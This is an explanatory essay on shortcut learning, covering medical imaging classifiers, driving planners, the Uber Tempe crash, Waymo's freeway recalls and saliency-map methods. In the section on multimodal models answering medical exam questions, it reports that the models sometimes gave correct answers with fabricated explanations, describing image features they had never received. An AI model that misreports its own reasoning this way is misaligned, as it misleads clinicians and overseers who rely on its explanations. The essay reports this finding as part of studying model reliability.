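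DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with negative films from the NIH and positive ones from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites. They also built a second dataset that looked safer, whose positive and negative films came from the same region of Spain, though still from separate collections. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The average AUC of networks trained on the first dataset fell from 0.992 on new films from that dataset to 0.76 on the second. For networks trained on the second dataset, it fell from 0.995 on new films from that dataset to 0.70 on the first. The first set of networks lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost 60%.

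The researchers considered less damaging explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so the size of the model did not cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. They checked this because some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs, which could have made the Spanish films harder to classify.

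They then altered the suspected cues. In one pair of films, they exchanged the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Putting the positive film's marker on the negative film raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Exchanging random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative film, where they usually appeared in the positive source, raised the estimate from about 1 in 75,000 to almost 1%. These are single examples, but they fit the saliency maps, which often highlighted markers and image edges.

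The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to alter negative films so that they looked positive, and positive films so that they looked negative. The altered films had different markers and borders, but they also had cloudier or clearer lungs, a change a radiologist would recognise.

The usual way to check a suspicious score is external validation, which means testing on data from places that contributed nothing to training. A network can still pass this test by using a shortcut if the same shortcut works in the new place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in images from both the training source and outside sources. The patient's position also differed between COVID-19-positive and negative images in both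 of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognised men would score above chance in both without using any signs of disease.

This weakens the link between premises 3 and 4. Good results at a second hospital are evidence that a classifier's outputs will be accurate at similar hospitals, whatever cue it uses. They are evidence that its reasoning is sound only if the likely wrong cues predict the disease less well at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They give strong evidence that the half that disappeared in outside tests did not come from those signs. For the rest, they show that some shortcuts could also have worked in the outside tests, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

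### When the cue is partly the disease

The evidence from brain scans is less clear-cut. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in magnetic resonance images. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Many researchers first run a program that removes the skull from each image, and Tinauer and colleagues suspected that the outline it leaves was influencing the result.

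Researchers trained networks on images of whole heads, images of brains without skulls, and versions of both in which every point was either black or white. These two-tone versions lose the contrast between grey and white brain tissue but keep the brain's shape.

| Image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole head | 71% |
| Skull removed | 82% |
| Skull removed, black and white (three brightness cut-offs) | 78%, 80% and 82% |

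Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect because the networks needed little besides volume and outline. But the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use brain volume to help diagnose it. A network that measures shrinkage is using a sound cue, even if its developers expected it to examine the tissue more closely. The outline reflects shrinkage, but it also reflects how one program trims the edge of the brain, which is not a sound cue. The experiment does not separate these two influences.

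The study also does not establish what the original network relied on, because the black-and-white results come from newly trained networks, which might have reached the same accuracy in a different way. Their relevance maps resembled those of the original only moderately, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. The study therefore shows that a network can reach this score without the fine contrast, but not that the original network ignored it.

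### Two machines of the same model

Using identical equipment everywhere may not avoid this problem. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue gives off. They examined four machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and worn or broken sensors.

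Two of the machines supplied images of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. After the team corrected the images for the known faults, a network could still tell which machine had made an image, with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 when the network was given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, imaged at several wavelengths.

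The team then varied the correlation between machine and illness in the training data, measured by φ, which ranges from −1 to 1. With equal numbers of patients on each machine and half of all patients ill, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of patients on one machine were ill and 25% on the other. Disease classifiers trained with a correlation this strong did well when the test data had the same imbalance, but got steadily worse as the imbalance in the test data weakened or reversed. At the maximum correlation, the classifiers relied entirely on the machine. Bias was already visible at a φ of 0.25, or 62.5% against 37.5%, an imbalance that could easily arise by chance in a small study.

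Classifiers trained on balanced data showed no such bias, although their early layers still encoded the machine. Bender and colleagues suggest that the biased classifiers relied on the shortcut because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. If the machine were harder to recognise or the disease easier to diagnose, classifiers might tolerate more imbalance without becoming biased. The two machines were also different versions of the same machine model, so part of the effect may come from design changes rather than differences between individual machines.

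### A true prediction that is wrong for treatment

In all these cases the danger is that a cue will stop predicting the disease. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a different problem in the asthma case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a separate system that learned readable rules from the same data produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

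Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients overall, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Of those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. The data then support

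P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05

whereas the hospital that is deciding whom to send home needs

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20

A model that learned the first figure would make accurate predictions for its test set and for any other hospital that treated asthma the same way, so external validation at such hospitals would not expose the problem. The predictions would become wrong only when a hospital acted on them and withheld the care they depended on.

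More data of the same kind could not correct this, because patients with asthma seldom went without intensive care. The failure lies partly in premise 2, because the test scored predictions of death under existing treatment and the decision depended on something else. It also lies in premise 3, because using the model would change the conditions under which doctors had collected the data.

Zech and colleagues point to a similar risk with chest drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs. A classifier that relies on detecting the drain may remain accurate at other hospitals, because they use the same treatment, and still miss patients who have not been treated.

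### Right answers without the image

The networks discussed so far were each trained for one diagnosis. Large multimodal models, which accept text and images together and can answer questions on almost any topic, have since scored highly on medical tests. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question described a patient and included at least one image. The researchers asked the questions with and without the images, and repeated the comparison on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer from the text alone.

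| Model | NEJM, with / without image | JAMA, with / without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |
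| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% / 25.3% | 38.2% / 32.6% | Not reported |

The JAMA results are more informative about the test than about the models. If a description of the patient's symptoms is enough to identify the disease, a good doctor could also answer without the picture, so a high score on such questions is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

The 175 image-dependent questions are more informative. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image, which is extraordinarily unlikely to be luck on that many questions. To find the source of the extra points, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Once they had replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%. A model that had memorised the answer to each question should still have found it. The models seem instead to have drawn on the combination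 of options, perhaps because examiners choose wrong answers that resemble the right one.

With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. So the models did use the images, and their ability to guess without them does not show that they guessed when they had them.

In a further test, Gu and colleagues kept the wording of 40 questions but substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both scores remained well above chance, so the models often answered according to the new image. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Still, a drop of more than 30 points suggests that part of the original score depended on familiar pairings of image and answer.

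GPT-4o's 3.4% has a different cause. The model often declined to answer when the image was missing, and the test marked this as wrong. In a clinic, declining to diagnose from a missing image would be correct. The scoring therefore violated premise 2 by rewarding models that guessed.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, these models can write out their reasons. Gu and colleagues read some of these explanations and found correct answers supported by false statements, including descriptions of features in images that the model had not received. Such an explanation cannot describe how the model reached its answer. The researchers do not report how often this happened, so the audit shows that a correct answer can come with invented reasons, but not that it usually does.

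These percentages do not describe the newer models that developers have released since. There was progress among the six models tested, with GPT-5 scoring 20 points higher than the older GPT-4o on the image-dependent questions when both had the image. But GPT-5 was also far more likely to answer when the image was missing.

### How common these failures are

We can't estimate from these studies how often classifiers rely on shortcuts, because most of the researchers chose data in which they had reason to suspect one. Some also created the correlation themselves to test how a network would respond to it. Zech and colleagues found significant drops in performance in three of five naturally occurring comparisons, but these covered only one disease and three hospital systems.

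COVID-19 imaging gives the broadest indication of the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found, a year into the pandemic, a lack of clinically viable radiology models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. Few patients seem to have been exposed to the faulty models. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the models his team studied was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

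Careful data collection can help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks each designed to detect a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-positive films from negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the films in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method checks only the chosen properties, so a collection can pass on sharpness and contrast while its side markers or patient positions still reveal the diagnosis.

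## Evidence from autonomous driving

A diagnostic classifier usually passes its output to a doctor, but a classifier in a self-driving car passes its output to other programs, which decide within a fraction of a second whether to brake. Some of these programs can compensate for the classifier's mistakes, while others can make a small mistake fatal. The car's movements also change what its cameras record next, and a test on stored images does not capture this effect. Driving is therefore a hard case for premise 2 of the argument from a test score to trust (that the errors counted are the errors that matter) and for premise 3 (that the conditions of use resemble the test).

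### From an image to a decision

A conventional driving system works in stages. Detection locates an object, and classification assigns it a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the object will go next, and planning chooses a path for the car that avoids it. The class matters mainly for prediction, because a cyclist in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane, while a pedestrian in the same place will probably cross it.

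Tracking lets the system tolerate brief errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. The tracker loses the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A per-image score is the same whether the fourteen misses are scattered or consecutive, although only consecutive misses cause the crash.

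Suppose a car's detector runs at ten frames a second and finds pedestrians in 99.9% of frames, and the car will hit anyone the detector misses for two seconds. If the errors were independent, the probability of twenty misses in a row would be 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, and no fleet would ever see such a crash.

But the twenty frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light, so their errors are seldom independent. Let m be the share of frames in which the detector misses a particular pedestrian. The per-frame score depends only on the average of m over all pedestrians. If the errors on each individual are otherwise independent, the probability of twenty misses in a row is the average of m²⁰, which comes almost entirely from the few people with the highest m. All four of these invented detectors are 99.9% accurate per frame:

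| Whom the detector misses | Probability of twenty misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in 0.1% of frames | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| One person in 500, in half of frames | About 2 in a billion |
| One person in 900, in 90% of frames | About 1 in 7,400 |
| One person in 1,000, in every frame | 1 in 1,000 |

How much the errors depend on one another varies with their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a way to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats errors that rain causes in successive frames as independent. It contrasts these with sensor errors caused by a reflective car, which will continue once they start. Someone can deliberately create a similarly lasting cause of error by altering a road sign with paint or stickers. If the altered sign fools a classifier, it may do so in frame after frame as the car approaches, and high average accuracy on ordinary signs does not reveal this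 risk.

In simulations of one vehicle following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions fell as the detection rate for the vehicle ahead rose to about 75%, but higher rates made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

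| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
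| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The system detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. At ten frames a second, that would be more than fifty wrong labels in a row.

The wrong labels were so harmful because the system discarded an object's tracking history each time its class changed, and treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. At an ordinary walking pace, the woman would have moved about four metres sideways between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact, and a tracker that kept her earlier positions could have registered this movement under any label. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the system did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk meant to cross. It could have predicted her path only if it had continuously classified her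 as a pedestrian and measured her movement.

The car still had time to stop when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. At 44 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop under Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 110 metres away when the system first detected her, about 50 metres away when it classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, and only about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

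Several other failures were unrelated to classification. The system was designed to delay braking for one second after recognising an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the hardest braking it was permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the system would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

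The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. She had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and little supervision of operators. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

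The classifier may still have influenced some of these design choices. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second delay out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Engineers who expect many false alarms have a reason to make the brakes less responsive, which makes true alarms less useful.

Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those trips tested the car together with an operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency, so they were poor evidence of what the car would do when the operator looked away. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the situation was not especially unusual.

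After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation does not show how much better classification alone would have helped.

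### Scoring a planned path

Many newer systems are end-to-end planners, in which a single network turns sensor data into a path for the car to follow. Such a network is not strictly a classifier, but a high score raises the same question about which features it depends on.

Open-loop evaluation tests a planner on recordings of human driving. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the traditional score is the average distance between that path and the one the human took. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls a car, usually a simulated one, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces next.

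A planner that steers one degree too far left will be 35 centimetres off after 20 metres. This lowers the score in an open-loop test only slightly, and the error doesn't accumulate because the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, a car that doesn't correct the error will be 3.5 metres off after 200 metres, about the width of a lane.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores conflict. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe alternative, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human driver overtook, and usually leave out how other road users would respond. Closed-loop scores are also imperfect, because they depend on the simulator and on the program that turns a path into steering and braking.

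*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner could score well on nuScenes, then a common open-loop benchmark, with very little information about its surroundings. The researchers built a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading planners that use cameras.

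| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit something | Planned paths that cross the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, no data on the car's motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

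About 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. Ego-MLP's weakness appeared only when Li and colleagues devised a measure that counts paths leaving the road. Without motion data, UniAD's paths were almost three times as far from the human driver's as Ego-MLP's were, but they left the road less often.

With blank images, VAD could not detect any objects, but its average distance error rose by only nine centimetres. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images unchanged raised the error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. A good driver also uses the car's speed, but it is a fault to rely on it so heavily that losing sight of the road barely changes the plan. VAD still made some use of its cameras, since collisions in its planned paths rose by more than half without them.

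### Causal confusion

Planners that learn by imitation face a further problem, because their data contain traces of the human driver's earlier actions. In an invented example, a planner makes ten decisions a second and the human brakes once a minute for a few seconds. The rule "do whatever the driver did a moment ago" is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, which is twice in 600 decisions, so its accuracy is 99.7%. But a car that is already moving when it starts following this rule will never brake, because it has only its own last action to copy.

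*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It does well on recorded driving, where the light and the braking always coincide, but on the road it fails to brake when it should, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car.

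In the notation of causal inference, a recorded test set concerns

P(action | observation)

whereas a planner in control needs

P(action | do(observation))

where "do" means that somebody sets the observation from outside, without the events that normally produce it. Switching on the dashboard light by hand would not make a human driver brake. The two probabilities differ for the light but agree for the pedestrian, who really is a cause of braking. In the example of asthma and pneumonia, using a model to decide treatment would likewise have changed the conditions that made its predictions true.

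De Haan and colleagues tested this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this reduced the network's error on held-out recordings but made the network play worse. They also cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared driving networks with and without the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without |
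|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A developer who chose the network with the lower held-out error would pick the one that drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the same network also did worse on the other driving measures.

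To fix this, the team trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then found the best subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods supply information that the recordings lack.

The problem can also arise without anyone adding a cue. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks driving in simulated towns learned that a stationary car usually stays stationary, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The researchers call this the inertia problem. They tried to reduce it by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it rely more on cues such as traffic lights.

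Researchers have not found a general solution. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has needed either its own fix or expensive, repeated consultation with an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Some researchers dispute the causal explanation and blame the distribution shift that builds up as a network's actions affect its later inputs. Under either explanation, low error on recorded driving is poor evidence that the network will drive well.

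### Shortcuts in recent planners

Developers have since changed both the planners and the tests. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to the design of earlier planners, which gave the planning stage direct access to the car's speed and motion. The paper's planner, which has a separate branch that uses only the car's surroundings, relied much less on speed and motion.

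A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, leaves out most of the trivial scenes. It simulates four seconds of driving and scores the planner on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, rather than on how closely it follows the human driver's path. The test is still largely open-loop, because the planner cannot revise its path after the start and, in the original version, other road users repeat their recorded movements.

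In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a planner needs to see the current traffic to perform well. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored data from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot, and retrained the planning stage to use it. The stored data contains the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it usually is, but not the vehicles and people there now. They also ran the planner on Bench2Drive, which has 220 closed-loop routes in a simulator, and on RealEngine, which can insert extra road users into a scene.

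| Test | Cameras | Memories, no cameras | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed without an infraction | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine closed-loop score | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine score with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.8, a planner that could not see the traffic came within three points of one that could. This is partly due to a leak like the one behind causal confusion. If the recorded driver had already begun to brake, the car's initial motion revealed it, and the planner could use a remembered crosswalk or junction as a cue to keep braking. The planner also drove cautiously, which prevents most collisions within four seconds. On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car at a standstill, so its initial motion gives no such clue.

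These results show that a planner can score 91 on NAVSIM without seeing other road users, but the camera version of DrivoR may still take them into account. Löwens and colleagues also checked whether DrivoR had memorised the test locations, and found that removing those locations from its training data did not lower its scores.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and partly supports NAVSIM. Among seven planners, distance from the human's path did not significantly predict closed-loop performance. UniAD had the smallest distance error and the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM scores were much better predictors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive driving scores across eight planners.

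Both findings can be true, because a correlation among existing planners need not hold for one that works differently. In the sample that Wang and colleagues compiled, planners scoring between 89 and 92 on NAVSIM had Bench2Drive driving scores between 67 and 89. The planner that drove from memory scored 91.1 on NAVSIM but 34.7 on Bench2Drive. The correlation is also weak evidence about safety in particular. NAVSIM's collision measure correlated with the driving score at 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress measure. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came fifth of the eight planners on Bench2Drive, partly because that benchmark penalises slow driving.

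A good closed-loop score also does not show that a planner is reasoning soundly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the signals inside planners that did well in closed-loop tests. In near-collisions, these planners often failed to predict in time what the surrounding vehicles would do. Correcting these internal predictions made the planned paths safer, which is evidence that the planners use the predictions and that the errors affect safety.

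Planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, have improved closed-loop scores further. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is still unclear whether the gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language. Analysing more driving data may not settle the question. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that training data alone cannot separate a spurious cue from the true cause if the two appear together in every environment. Its method uses outside knowledge, flagging objects that strongly affect a plan although physics suggests they are irrelevant.

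### Waymo's record

The driving record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is much more direct evidence of reliability than any benchmark. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study covering about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

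This evidence avoids several weaknesses of a test set. Nobody chose the situations in advance, and the figures count injuries, which people care about, rather than wrong labels. The total includes injuries from any rare situations the cars met. The cars have also driven enough miles to compare injury rates, but not enough to settle the rate of deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of those miles were driven by earlier versions.

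The total gives little information about any one kind of rare situation, such as a freeway construction closure. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections it made after that pause.

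*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That recall covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. A second recall covered the same vehicles because they had failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. One of the two problems still had no fix at the end of November.

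None of the eleven closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to the injury rate. A car could repeat this mistake many times and keep its 82% advantage. But eleven incidents without an injury are very weak evidence that the mistake is harmless. If the incidents were independent, as many as 24% of such incidents could cause an injury, at 95% confidence. The people at risk also include road workers on foot, who have little protection from a car.

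The incidents do not show which stage of the system failed. The cars may have missed the cones and signs, or they may have recognised the closure and planned a path through it anyway.

California will not let Waymo's cars return to its freeways without a driver until the company demonstrates that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More miles of ordinary driving would not meet that condition. The restriction does not apply to city streets, where Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week.

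## What explanation methods can show about a classifier's reasons

A test score cannot show whether a classifier uses sound cues, yet premise 4 of the argument from a test score to trust assumes that it uses them. Researchers have developed many methods for examining the classifier itself, and one of them exposed a classifier's reliance on the source tag in the horse photographs. Other researchers have since tested these methods, often by building a classifier whose strategy they knew and checking whether the explanation matched it.

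### Relevance propagation by hand

Most explanation methods for images produce a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the input that the method scores as important to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the values it receives by weights and passes on the sum. Relevance propagation divides the network's output among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

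If unit i has the value xᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Its relevance is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where k runs over all the units that feed unit j. The shares of each Rⱼ add up to one, so every layer has the same total, and the pixel scores sum to the network's output.

Take an invented network that scores photographs for "horse" from three inputs: a horse's shape (value 2), grass (value 1) and a source tag (value 1). It has two hidden units, A and B:

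- A = 1 × shape + 2 × grass = 2 + 2 = 4
- B = 1 × shape + 4 × tag = 2 + 4 = 6
- Output = 0.5 × A + 1 × B = 2 + 6 = 8

The backward pass assigns 2 of the 8 units of relevance to A and 6 to B. Shape and grass each supplied half of A, so each gets 1 unit. Shape supplied a third of B and the tag two-thirds, so shape gets 2 more units and the tag gets 4.

| Input | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total |
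|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tag | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Half of the score for "horse" came from the tag. Erasing the tag would lower the output from 8 to 4, a drop equal to the tag's relevance.

A cue's relevance does not always match the effect of erasing it. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it finds the shape, the tag or both. It can do this with the units C = shape + tag and D = max(0, shape + tag − 1), and the output C − D. When both cues are present with a value of 1, C is 2, D is 1 and the output is 1. Propagation gives C a relevance of 2 and D a relevance of −1, and each unit splits its relevance equally between the cues, so shape and tag get 0.5 each. Yet erasing the tag would leave the output at 1. The equal split is a fair division of credit, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the answer depended on the tag.

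Different maps can also meet the requirement that the scores sum to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several rules that preserve the sum, including one that distributes relevance in proportion to the squares of the weights and ignores the input values. Applied to the bottom layer of the first network, this rule gives the horse's shape 0.75, the grass 1.6 and the tag 5.65, so the grass now scores higher than the shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it in the bottom layer of networks that played video games, because black pixels have a value of zero and can't receive relevance under the ordinary rule.

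### Sorting maps into strategies

Nobody can carefully inspect thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with spectral relevance analysis. Their program makes a map for every image of interest, shrinks the maps to a common size and measures how similar they are. It then looks for groups of maps that resemble one another more than they resemble maps in other groups.

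The eigenvalues of a matrix, L, show the number of groups. Each diagonal entry of L is the total strength of one map's links, and each other entry is minus the strength of the link between two maps. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Weak links between groups raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. Suppose maps 1 and 2 are linked with strength 1, maps 3 and 4 with strength 1, and maps 2 and 3 with strength 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, and the jump from the second eigenvalue to the third shows that there are two groups.

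An analyst can then look at a few maps from each group. The team discovered in this way that its neural network was using the borders of aeroplane photographs. The program only sorts the maps, so a person still has to recognise that a group reflects an unsound cue. The method also works best when the classifier uses the cue on some images and not others. If every X-ray of an ill patient had the same marker in the same corner, the maps might all look alike and form a single group.

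### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object a person would look at. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular maps depend on the classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

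Plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, changed as the team randomised the network's layers. So did Grad-CAM maps, which are coarser and use the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values along the way, produced almost the same map throughout. For two other methods, including Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after several more blocks of layers were random.

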